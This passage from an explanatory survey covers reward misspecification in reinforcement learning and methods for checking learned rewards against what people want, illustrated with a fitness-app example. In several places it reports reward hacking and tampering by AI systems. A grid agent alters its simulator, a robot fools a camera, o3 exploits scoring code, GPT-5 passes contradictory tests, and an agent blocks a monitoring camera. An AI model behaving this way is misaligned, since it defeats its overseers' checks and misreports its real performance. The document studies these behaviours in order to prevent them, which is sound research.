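Suppose that under the starting policy, the chance of a reward error larger than x is 1/x². A new policy can add about 10 to its average reward by producing errors of 1,000 in 1% of cases, up from one in a million, with a KL divergence from the starting policy of about 0.08. It can get the same 10 from errors of a million in one case per 100,000, with a KL divergence of only about 0.00015. By producing ever larger and rarer errors, a policy can raise its average reward by any amount without improving true value, while the KL divergence stays close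 to zero.

With light-tailed errors, such as those following a bell curve, extreme values are so rare that this trick incurs too large a KL penalty. Kwa and colleagues prove that if such errors are also unrelated to true value, and true value has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty makes true value grow without limit. In practice, errors are probably related to true value. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, allow for this and find that the conclusion stays qualitatively the same for light-tailed goals and errors.

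The real reward models tested so far look light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues examined two and found no clear sign of heavy tails, even when they searched for text with unusually high rewards. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) reports that common open reward models usually look light-tailed on familiar prompts, so its experiments had to add heavy tails artificially. A reward based on an uncapped step count or a bank balance might be heavy-tailed. Capping a reward removes heavy tails but doesn't prevent ordinary overoptimisation, as plan C shows with rewards between 0 and 1.

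### Low error on the training data

Developers usually check a reward model by measuring its error on examples like those it learned from. In 2024, Lukas Fluri and colleagues proved that this check can be badly misleading. A low enough average error guarantees that the policy trained on the reward has low regret. But for any fixed level of error, some realistic training datasets allow a reward model to reach that level and still lead to a policy with high regret. Penalising departures from a starting policy doesn't remove the problem in general.

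The fitness plans show why both results hold. Suppose a reward model scores A and B perfectly but gives C a score of 1.0 instead of 0.4. Since C makes up 2% of the data, the average error is only 0.012. A chatbot that maximises this reward writes C every time and gets a true reward 0.5 lower than if it always wrote A. An average error below 0.01 would have prevented this, because C's score could not then have exceeded A's. But if C made up 0.1% of the data, the error would have to be below 0.0005. The required accuracy depends on the rarest behaviour that the policy might adopt, and an ordinary test set contains very few examples of it.

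*How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) evaluates a learned reward by the true reward of the policy trained on it. This is the right test in principle, but outside a simulation someone has to observe the policy's behaviour and judge it.

People's judgements can also mislead a learner systematically. Someone may rate being at the gym highly because training usually follows, and an app that learned its reward from such ratings might keep them at the gym without getting them to train. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that a reward learned from judgements that mix up means and ends can lead to a policy that loses 1 point per step in a problem where the best policy gains points.

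### A theorem about very capable agents

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much a designer would have to tell an extremely capable agent to make it safe. In their model, the designer fixes a proxy reward that depends only on outcomes. The agent then learns exactly how its environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

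They compare its results with two baselines. One is a policy chosen with no knowledge of the environment or of what the designer wants, like an untrained humanoid robot that falls over and lies there, useless but harmless. The other is a capable agent that maximises a reward unrelated to what anybody wants, and might rearrange the whole world to do it. They call a result catastrophic if it falls below a chosen threshold between these baselines.

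The theorem gives the minimum information, in bits, that the proxy must contain about the true reward to stay above the threshold:

bits ≥ (1/p) × [s log₂(s/u) + (1 − s) log₂((1 − s)/(1 − u))]

Here s is the threshold, and u is the average true value from maximising an unrelated reward, plus half a standard deviation. For the outcome that is easiest to achieve, p is the chance that a capable agent aiming for it could bring it about. If p is small, the designer has to identify many good outcomes, because most of them will be unreachable.

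With s = 0.5, u = 0.01 and p = one in a million, the minimum is about 2.3 million bits, or 290 kilobytes, which is smaller than many photographs. Marklund and colleagues reach a prohibitive figure by suggesting that describing one safe outcome might take terabytes, and that a designer might need to describe millions or billions. The theorem proves the formula, but the alarming conclusion also depends on these estimates.

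It also depends on the strong assumption that the values of different outcomes are independent, so an agent that learns one outcome is terrible learns nothing about a nearly identical one. A second theorem allows groups of outcomes to share a value, and p becomes the chance of reaching some outcome in a group. Marklund and colleagues argue that p would stay tiny. But if a broad group such as "everyone is alive and the power grid works" had a single value, a capable agent could almost always reach it, and p would be close to 1. The severity of the problem therefore depends on whether a few broad categories can describe what people value.

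The theorem also applies only to a reward fixed in advance. Marklund and colleagues suggest that continually learning people's preferences might be a solution, but leave this to future work.

### Exploiting a reward and tampering with it

One example is a coding agent that manages software for an electricity grid. Its reward is higher when there are fewer power cuts and when its code passes tests in a simulator. Most power cuts are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them. It then alters the simulator so that the code still passes.

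Loosening the limits exploits a wrong reward, because it really does reduce power cuts. Altering the simulator is *reward tampering*, which means interfering with the process that produces the reward. A fitness app exploits its reward if it makes its user walk instead of sleep. It tampers with the reward if it falsifies the readings, and with the feedback if it pressures the user into giving a high rating.

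Adding safety limits to the reward would fix the first problem with the grid, but the agent could still tamper with the new measurement if it had access to the simulator. Skalse and colleagues treat tampering as a special case of reward hacking. They note that the boundary is imprecise, since a reward could in principle penalise tampering if the system can observe the effects of the tampering. They mention a robot that placed itself between a working camera and an object so that it seemed to have grasped the object.

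### How often models exploit flawed rewards

How often a model exploits its scoring varies widely with the task. In June 2025 the evaluation group METR reported that OpenAI's o3 had done so in 39 of 128 runs (30%) on one set of AI research tasks, but in only 8 of 1,087 runs (0.7%) on a broader set of software tasks. METR suggested that the difference might arise because the model could see the full scoring code in the research tasks.

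*ImpossibleBench*, a benchmark by Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini, alters programming tasks so that the tests contradict the written instructions. A model can pass only by taking a shortcut, and GPT-5 passed 76% of the time on one version. Because the tasks are designed to elicit cheating, this figure is weak evidence of how often the model cheats in ordinary work, where an honest solution usually exists.

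Training can raise the rate, as it did in the rubric experiments with a weak judge model, but the rate can also rise without any change to the model. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* describes an automatic search over prompts in which one change raised a score for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by imitating the expected vocabulary, but did not improve the system's precision at finding defects.

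### Staying close to a trusted policy

The most common countermeasure is to subtract a KL penalty from the reward. Gao and colleagues found that this did not improve the gold score at a given KL divergence and worked much like stopping training early. They warned that the result might depend on their settings.

Laidlaw and colleagues propose two changes. They compare how often two policies reach each situation and take each action there, rather than only which actions they choose. A small turn of a steering wheel barely changes a car's actions but can put it in a different lane. They also replace KL with the *chi-squared divergence*, which penalises rare behaviour more heavily:

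χ² = sum of (new frequency² / trusted frequency) − 1

The policy then maximises

average proxy reward − λ√χ², with λ = σ√(1 − r²)

where r is the correlation between proxy and true reward under the trusted policy and σ is the proxy's standard deviation. For the fitness plans, λ is about 0.034. Always writing A scores 0.59, the original mixture 0.55 and always writing C 0.40, so the penalty puts the plans in the right order. It would also catch the heavy-tailed trick above, since χ² stays near 100 in both versions while KL shrinks towards zero.

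Laidlaw and colleagues tested this on traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose control and a language model. In all four, penalising differences in the situations reached gave more true reward than penalising differences in actions. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) extend this in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* by training the policy against the worst reward that still has the assumed correlation with the proxy. Across five environments, this gave better worst-case results than the earlier method.

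Both methods need an estimate of r, which nobody can calculate without knowing the true reward. Both also rely on the trusted policy for information, so, like inverse reward design, they discourage anything unfamiliar, whether good or bad.

### Ensembles and limited optimisation

An *ensemble* is a group of reward models trained separately on the same task. The policy might receive the lowest of their scores, so that one model scoring an answer too highly is no longer enough to earn a high reward. In experiments modelled on those of Gao and colleagues, Thomas Coste and others found that this nearly eliminated overoptimisation when choosing the best of n answers. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues concluded that ensembles reduce reward hacking without eliminating it, because the models often make the same errors. If every model learned from raters who liked a confident tone, they would all score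 plan C too highly.

Another option is to optimise less. A *quantiliser* picks at random from the top-scoring share of what a trusted policy would do. If it picked from the top 51% of the fitness plans, it would write A 96% of the time and C 4% of the time, for an average quality of 0.88. If it picked from the top 2%, it would write only C. To choose the share well, the designer needs some idea of how common the bad high-scoring plans are.

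Marklund and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition, some limited amount of optimisation can beat an uninformed policy even when the proxy contains very little information. This result, which they call Goldilocks' law, shows that a suitable proxy and limit exist, but not how to find them. Gao and colleagues could see where their curves peaked because they had a gold model, which a developer working with real users lacks.

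### Relearning the reward during training

Another remedy is to keep updating the reward model as the policy changes, as Christiano and colleagues did by collecting new comparisons. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) does this without new human judgements. It periodically refits the reward model during training, giving more weight to old examples that the current policy is likely to produce. This improved results on summarisation and chatbot tasks. However, reweighting can't help with answers unlike any in the old data, which still need new human judgements.

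*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses human feedback to correct a flawed proxy reward, and proves that, under its assumptions, a policy optimised for the repaired reward does no worse than a trusted policy.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show how updating an incomplete reward can make it useful. Each time, the reward should include the attributes for which a little more of the limited resources would help most. In the example with training and rest, rewarding training is right at first, but the person should stop or change the reward once more rest would help as much as more training. The guarantee requires that the robot change the world slowly compared with how often the person updates the reward, that it not waste resources, and that it not interfere with the updates.

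### Short-horizon approval

MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval) is designed to remove an agent's incentive to cheat through multi-step plans. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, proposed it in January 2025. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with all the rewards that follow, whereas MONA credits it only with its immediate reward plus the approval of an overseer, who judges how promising the action looks for the future. If an early step is useful only because it makes later cheating possible, that step gets no credit for the reward from cheating.

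In one experiment, a language model first wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write easy tests that its code would pass, but MONA largely prevented this. In a simulated warehouse, an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole while a camera watched. With ordinary training, the agent learned to block the camera and push in more boxes for extra reward, but with MONA it did not.

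MONA doesn't prevent cheating that takes a single step, and it fails if the overseer approves of a harmful action. It also makes the agent less capable, because the agent can't learn a long plan whose early steps look pointless to the overseer. Silver and Sutton criticised experts' prejudgement for the same reason.

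## How to check a learned reward against what people want

A learned reward can fit its training data and still be wrong, so a developer has to test it on something else. The developer can compare it with another reward function, with people's choices, or with the behaviour of a policy trained on it. The developer can also examine the reward directly, and can check whether it measures what people meant by the goal.

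### Comparing two reward functions

Researchers often test a learning method on a problem where they know the true reward. They hide that reward from the method and compare it with the one the method learns. Subtracting one reward from the other is a misleading way to compare them. The two gym rewards, for instance, differed by up to 10 points on a step but led to the same behaviour. Conversely, if all of a reward's values are tiny, multiplying them by −1 hardly changes the numbers but reverses every preference.

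Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, solved this with a measure called *EPIC* (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which first puts both rewards into a standard form:

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + average of [γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Here s is the situation before a step, a the action and s′ the situation after it, while the capital letters stand for situations and actions drawn at random. If shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward, the averaged terms take the same amount away, so both gym rewards have the same standard form. EPIC then takes the correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards over a chosen set of steps:

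EPIC distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for unrelated ones and 1 for opposites. Gleave and colleagues proved that regret, the true reward lost by training on the learned reward, is at most a constant times this distance, but the constant can be large. With a discount of 0.99 and a distance of 0.1, the bound on regret is at least 160 times the typical reward for one step, which is more than most policies would earn in total.

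The proof also requires the chosen steps to include those that the trained policies will take. To show why, the researchers built a reward called Mirage for a simulated maze. It matches the true reward everywhere except at one out-of-the-way spot, where it pays more than the goal does. They compared it with a reward learned from preferences, using three sets of steps:

| Reward | EPIC distance, random steps | EPIC distance, expert's steps | EPIC distance, mixture | True return after training |
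|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

A policy trained on the true reward earned −5.2. On the expert's steps, Mirage seems 2,000 times closer to the truth than the learned reward, because the expert never goes near the spot where Mirage is wrong. Only the mixture put the two rewards in the right order. Wide coverage brings its own problem, though. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* points out that EPIC's random steps can fall outside a learned reward's training data, where its values are inaccurate. (That 2022 paper proposes a measure that uses the environment's real dynamics.)

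Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, also use the environment's dynamics. Their standard form averages over what an action really leads to:

c(s, a) = average over outcomes s′ of [R(s, a, s′) − V(s) + γV(s′)]

V(s) is the expected return from situation s under some fixed policy, such as acting at random. Dividing each standardised reward by its overall size ‖c‖ removes differences of scale:

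STARC distance = ‖ c₁/‖c₁‖ − c₂/‖c₂‖ ‖

This measure handles the two jogging rewards well. In the town where it rains on half the days, both give a jog an average value of 1, so the STARC distance between them is 0. In the town where it rains on 90% of days, one ranks jogging above staying in and the other ranks it below. The distance is then 2, the largest possible. EPIC's standard form doesn't use the chance of rain, so it counts the two rewards as different in both towns.

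Skalse and colleagues proved that a small STARC distance is necessary and sufficient for low worst-case regret in a given environment. Over 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the distance correlated with regret at 0.86, compared with 0.78 for EPIC. In larger environments, developers have to estimate the distance from samples, and the estimate can be far off. For a simulated robot arm, it was 0.90 for two equivalent rewards, whose true distance is 0, and 1.71 for two opposite ones. The estimates still ranked the rewards sensibly, but a developer could not use them to decide whether a reward was close enough.

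Both measures need a true reward for comparison, and nobody has one for "improve my fitness". Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing rewards learned by different methods instead, since a reward is more likely to be right if several methods produce it. This works less well if all the methods learned from the same mistaken raters.

### Comparing a reward with a person's ranking

The *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient*, the score used to test EARS, can replace the true reward with a person's preferences. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, define it as

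coefficient = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs of runs that the person and the reward rank the same way, and Q is the number they rank in opposite ways. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only in the person's ranking.

Their example has four options for a self-driving car. A reward gives 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. The fourth option is a trip with a 10% chance of crashing, which is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. The reward therefore ranks the risky trip above staying parked, but most people would rank it below. The two rankings agree on the other five of the six pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1) / 6, or about 0.67.

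The one reversed pair matters most, even though the score may look decent. If a safe trip is impossible, a car trained on this reward will take the risky trip. The crash penalty would have to exceed 90 before staying parked scored higher than the risky trip. The coefficient gives every pair the same weight, so a developer should also read through the reversed pairs.

People have to rank or compare varied runs that begin from the same starting point. In a small grid world, 12 well-chosen runs gave nearly the same coefficients as 1,200. For the three fitness plans in the previous section, the learned reward ranks C above A above B, while true quality ranks A above B above C. Only one of the three pairs is in the same order in both rankings, so the coefficient is −0.33, which clearly shows a problem that the correlation of 0.88 didn't. But choosing plans at random can miss this problem, because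 C makes up only 2% of what the chatbot writes and a random sample of 12 plans would include it only about one time in five.

In one study, 11 reinforcement learning practitioners chose between pairs of reward functions. They picked the one that trained better policies 93% of the time when they could see the coefficient and 65% of the time when they couldn't. But the "expert" ranking used to compute the coefficient came from the game's own score, so the study did not test how well the coefficient works with a real person's preferences.

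In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) used the judgements of one of the researchers. Another 11 practitioners tuned the eight weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. Policies trained on their rewards reached the landing pad 63% of the time if the designer had seen the coefficient and 20% if not. With only five or six people in each group, the size of this difference is very uncertain. They also turned the coefficient into a training objective. A developer who tunes or trains a reward on a set of comparisons needs a fresh set to test it.

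### Testing reward models on new answers

Developers of language models usually check a reward model on a benchmark of answers it has not seen. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them real user requests that no earlier benchmark had used. For most prompts, the reward model must score one good answer above three bad ones, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The prompts test factual accuracy, following precise instructions, mathematics, safety and staying on topic.

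A sixth category contains prompts with several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow." A good reward model should score every correct colour above every wrong answer, without strongly favouring red over green. The best model in the paper scored 84.1% overall but only 66.3% on precise instructions.

These tests mostly measure correctness rather than what people like. Malik and colleagues avoided preference labels because they are subjective, and used programs, language models and manual checks to decide which answers were good. A high score therefore shows that a reward model can detect a false statement, but not that it can predict how much endurance a user would give up for flexibility.

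The benchmark score predicts results better when a developer uses the reward model to choose among answers than when they use it to train a policy. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 answers on a range of tasks. The quality of the chosen answers had a correlation of 0.87 with the benchmark score. The benchmark was much less useful when they trained policies on 17 reward models. It identified the worst reward models, but those scoring from about 50 to 68 produced similarly good policies. Some of the highest scorers did not improve the policy at all, because they were built on a different language model from the policy or had learned from different kinds of prompts. They recommend copying the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model rather than using the model itself.

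An earlier study, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), found that among the best reward models of the time, those with higher scores on the original RewardBench tended to produce worse policies.

Part of the reason is that accuracy counts every mistake equally. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* shows that over a limited amount of training, giving an answer the wrong score does little harm if the policy almost never writes that answer, or if the score is still below the policy's average. Measures that weight mistakes by their potential harm usually predicted training results better, though sometimes still weakly. Plan C fits this account, since it was rare at first and took a lot of optimisation to become common.

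### Watching what a trained policy does

The most direct test is to train a policy on the reward and see how good its behaviour is. When the true reward is known, regret measures this:

regret = J(best policy) − J(trained policy)

J is a policy's average true return. Dividing the regret by the gap in J between the best and worst policies puts it on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is the worst possible result. A chatbot that writes only fitness plan C instead of plan A has a regret of 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5, which is 1 on that scale.

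A policy can behave badly because training failed, even if the reward is right, and it can behave well under a wrong reward. Suppose a user prefers the gym to a walk and a walk to the sofa, but an app's learned reward ranks the gym first, the sofa second and the walk last. The app will correctly recommend the gym until the gym closes, and then it will recommend the sofa instead of a walk. Gleave and colleagues use an abstract version of this case to argue for comparing reward functions directly instead of judging them by the policies they produce.

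Their maze experiments show why a developer who does train a policy should train a fresh one on the finished reward. One method learned a reward and a policy together, and that policy earned a true return of −5.4, almost as high as that of a policy trained on the true reward. A second policy, trained from scratch on the same learned reward, earned −27.3. The learned reward was accurate only for the steps that the first policy took.

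People can check a learned reward by comparing the trained policy's behaviour with that of a policy they already trust, without knowing which is which. This shows whether training improved the behaviour, but not how far it is from the best possible, because nobody can calculate regret without knowing the true reward. The judges should not see the criteria used in training. In the medical rubric experiment, the panel preferred the trained model when it judged with the rubric, but the original model when it judged without it.

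Checking a sample can easily miss rare failures. If coaches read 300 training plans and find nothing dangerous, up to 1% of the app's plans could still be dangerous, at 95% confidence.

### Changing one thing and rescoring

A developer can also examine the reward without training anything. If the reward is a weighted sum, the first step is to measure how much each feature contributes to the differences between scores. The weights alone can mislead because they don't show how much each feature varies. If steps and sleep have equal weights but steps vary ten times as much from week to week, the reward mostly tracks steps.

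A neural network has no such list of weights, so the developer has to alter a case, score it again and see what changed. Using this method before any training, researchers found that a medical rubric gave more points for merely naming a relevant item than for giving the most important recommendation. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models, describes RM-Bench, a benchmark that applies the same idea more widely by testing whether scores respond to small changes in content and stay steady when only the style changes.

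When the reward comes from a judge model that explains its choices, a developer can also read the explanations. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two judge models whose accuracy on three benchmarks differed by less than one percentage point, using each to train the same small language model. With one judge, the trained model kept improving on tests of conversation, science and code. With the other, its reward kept rising while its scores on those tests collapsed.

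On one benchmark, the judge that caused the collapse gave reasons that missed the point for 59% of its correct choices, compared with 40% for the other judge. In the paper's illustration, a user writes that a presentation went terribly. The judge correctly picks a sympathetic reply over a cold one, but gives the reply's bulleted list as its reason. A policy trained with such a judge could learn to write lists instead of being sympathetic.

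Lai and colleagues then tested how well each measure predicted the quality of the trained models. The correlation was between 0.22 and 0.38 for accuracy alone, depending on the benchmark, and between 0.92 and 0.96 for being right with a sound reason. These figures come from only a few judges, several of which the researchers had trained themselves, so one collapsed policy could account for much of the difference.

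A judge model's explanation may also not give the real reason for its choice. Removing the bullet points and asking again would test that directly. Neither method finds a dependence that nobody thinks to look for. For example, a developer who never tries a hilly walk won't discover that the fitness reward treats it the same as a flat one.

### Whether the number measures the goal

A reward can pass all of these tests and still measure the wrong thing. For example, if the designer and the raters judge fitness by step count, and the reference reward is also based on step count, all three will agree perfectly.

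Social scientists have long had this problem with concepts such as intelligence and social class, which nobody can observe directly. They call such a concept a *construct*, and say a measure has *construct validity* if it captures the construct it is meant to. Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach brought these ideas to computing in *Measurement and Fairness* (2021), and several of the tests they describe apply easily to the fitness reward.

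A learned reward should cover the whole concept it is meant to measure. A fitness reward based on heart rate, sleep and steps leaves out strength and flexibility, so it fails if the user's idea of fitness includes them. The reward should also agree with established measures, such as a treadmill test, and should not track things unrelated to fitness. If people's scores rise when they start taking beta blockers or switch to a step counter that records more steps for the same walk, the reward is partly measuring medicine or equipment. Surrogate validation tries to determine whether the reward predicts later outcomes.

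Jacobs and Wallach also test a measure by the consequences of using it. Step counts might pass every other test before the app exists, then fail this one when users start shaking their phones to raise their counts.

These tests require a reasonably clear account of what the concept includes, and sometimes people don't agree on one. For example, a statistical test can show that the reward leaves out flexibility, but not whether flexibility is part of being fit.

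### Whose judgement counts

Averaging over people can hide the fact that a reward suits some of them and not others. For example, if 70 of 100 users like a strict coach, 30 like a gentle one, and each compares the two styles once, a reward that favours strictness has an overall coefficient of (70 − 30) / 100 = 0.4. The coefficient is 1 for each of the 70 and −1 for each of the 30, so reporting it separately for each person would show the disagreement.

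*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can follow individual preferences. It reports that its scores predict the quality of personalised answers much better than other benchmarks do, both when a reward model picks the best of several answers and when a policy trains on that model's rewards. The benchmark is useful if each user should get what they prefer, but not when someone else has a legitimate say, such as a doctor who thinks the user's favourite plan is dangerous or a partner whom the app wakes at five every morning.

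When people disagree, a developer can't use a measurement to settle whose view should prevail, but can ask each person about what they know best. The user knows best whether a fitter body is worth the lost evenings, while a physiotherapist is a better judge of whether a plan will injure someone. If the developer averaged their ratings, enough high ratings from users could outweigh a warning about injury.

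### Models that check each other

Language models can now write a reward, train a policy on it and judge the result, as LEARN-Opt and ROOT largely do. If the same model or closely related ones do all three, the evaluation becomes circular. For example, a model that interprets "fit" as "takes a lot of steps" may write a reward for steps and then rate a policy highly for maximising them.

Adding more judges helps only to the extent that their mistakes are independent. If three judges are each wrong 10% of the time, independently, all three are wrong in one case in 1,000. If they always make the same mistakes, that rises to one in 10. Judges from different companies are probably somewhere in between, since they are trained on much of the same text.

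The *R-Align* study has some of this circularity. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference reasons and also decided whether each judge's reasons matched them. When it was tested as a judge itself, it had the lowest rate of unsound reasons, 1.7% on RewardBench 2, compared with 3.4% for the next best model. Its reasons may have been the best, or it may have scored well because it was comparing them with references it had written. Lai and colleagues checked its decisions against human annotators, which makes the second explanation less worrying.

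They also trained judges to give sound reasons, and the best policy trained with one of these judges shows why independent evidence matters. Its scores rose a great deal on three conversation tests graded by language models, from 26.5 to 60.2 on one of them. But it scored 0.4 to 1.4 points lower than before training on all five tests with fixed answers or automatic checks, such as mathematics and code. The policy may have become better at conversation, since it trained on conversational prompts, but it may also have learned what language models score highly. Asking people to compare the conversations blind could help distinguish these explanations.

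Circularity can also come from the data. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues scored EARS on 500 runs. In some tests, the answers came from the reference reward, which they first had to convert into a form that could be applied to imagined outcomes. They fitted that conversion to the ranking of the same 500 runs, so the scores from those tests are probably somewhat too high. The tests in which a language model answered from a written description don't have this problem.

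A check on a learned reward avoids circularity if it uses evidence that the models involved did not produce and can't influence. For code, this evidence could come from hidden tests, and for a robot, from a sensor it can't reach. For fitness, it could come from a treadmill test at a clinic whose staff don't know which app the person used.

### A plan for the fitness app

A team that wanted to check a fitness reward could combine these methods, starting with the cheap ones:

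1. **Fix the outside measure first.** Before training anything, the team asks users what they mean by getting fitter and chooses tests that match, such as time on a treadmill and a measure of strength. A clinic runs these at the start and after six months, and also records injuries. The app never has access to the results.

2. **Collect rankings of varied weeks.** Each user ranks 12 descriptions of a week, which gives 66 pairs. Some should be weeks that a bad reward might score highly, such as seven hard sessions, 100,000 steps on four hours' sleep a night, or excellent readings from a watch that nobody wore. A physiotherapist ranks the same weeks for safety. The team keeps these rankings out of training, calculates the coefficient for each person and reads every reversed pair.

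3. **Ask again a month later.** If a user reverses 10% of their own pairs, their two rankings have a coefficient of 0.8 with each other. A reward that also scores 0.8 then agrees with the user about as well as the user does. A larger change may mean that the user's goal has shifted.

4. **Alter one detail at a time.** The team adds a hill to a walk, a sore knee to a good week, or a heart-rate drop caused by medicine, and rescores each case. If the reward doesn't change when a sore knee appears, it needs another input, not more comparisons.

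5. **Train fresh policies in simulation.** The team trains several, with weak to strong optimisation, and also tests them with the gym closed and in winter. Coaches who have not seen the reward compare the resulting plans with ordinary ones. If quality falls as optimisation gets stronger, the team limits the optimisation or repairs the reward.

6. **Run a randomised trial.** Half the users get the new app and half get a fixed plan that coaches already trust. With about 64 people in each group, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of half a standard deviation on the treadmill. The team agrees beforehand on the number of injuries that would stop it early.

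7. **Repeat the checks after each change to the reward.** The rankings and altered cases take days, so the team can redo them with new examples every time. A full trial takes six months, so between trials the team keeps a random group of users on the fixed plan and continues to send both groups to the clinic.

People in the trial may last longer on the treadmill but come to hate exercise. The team should report both results to users and let them decide whether to continue, because treadmill times don't measure whether the improvement was worth it.
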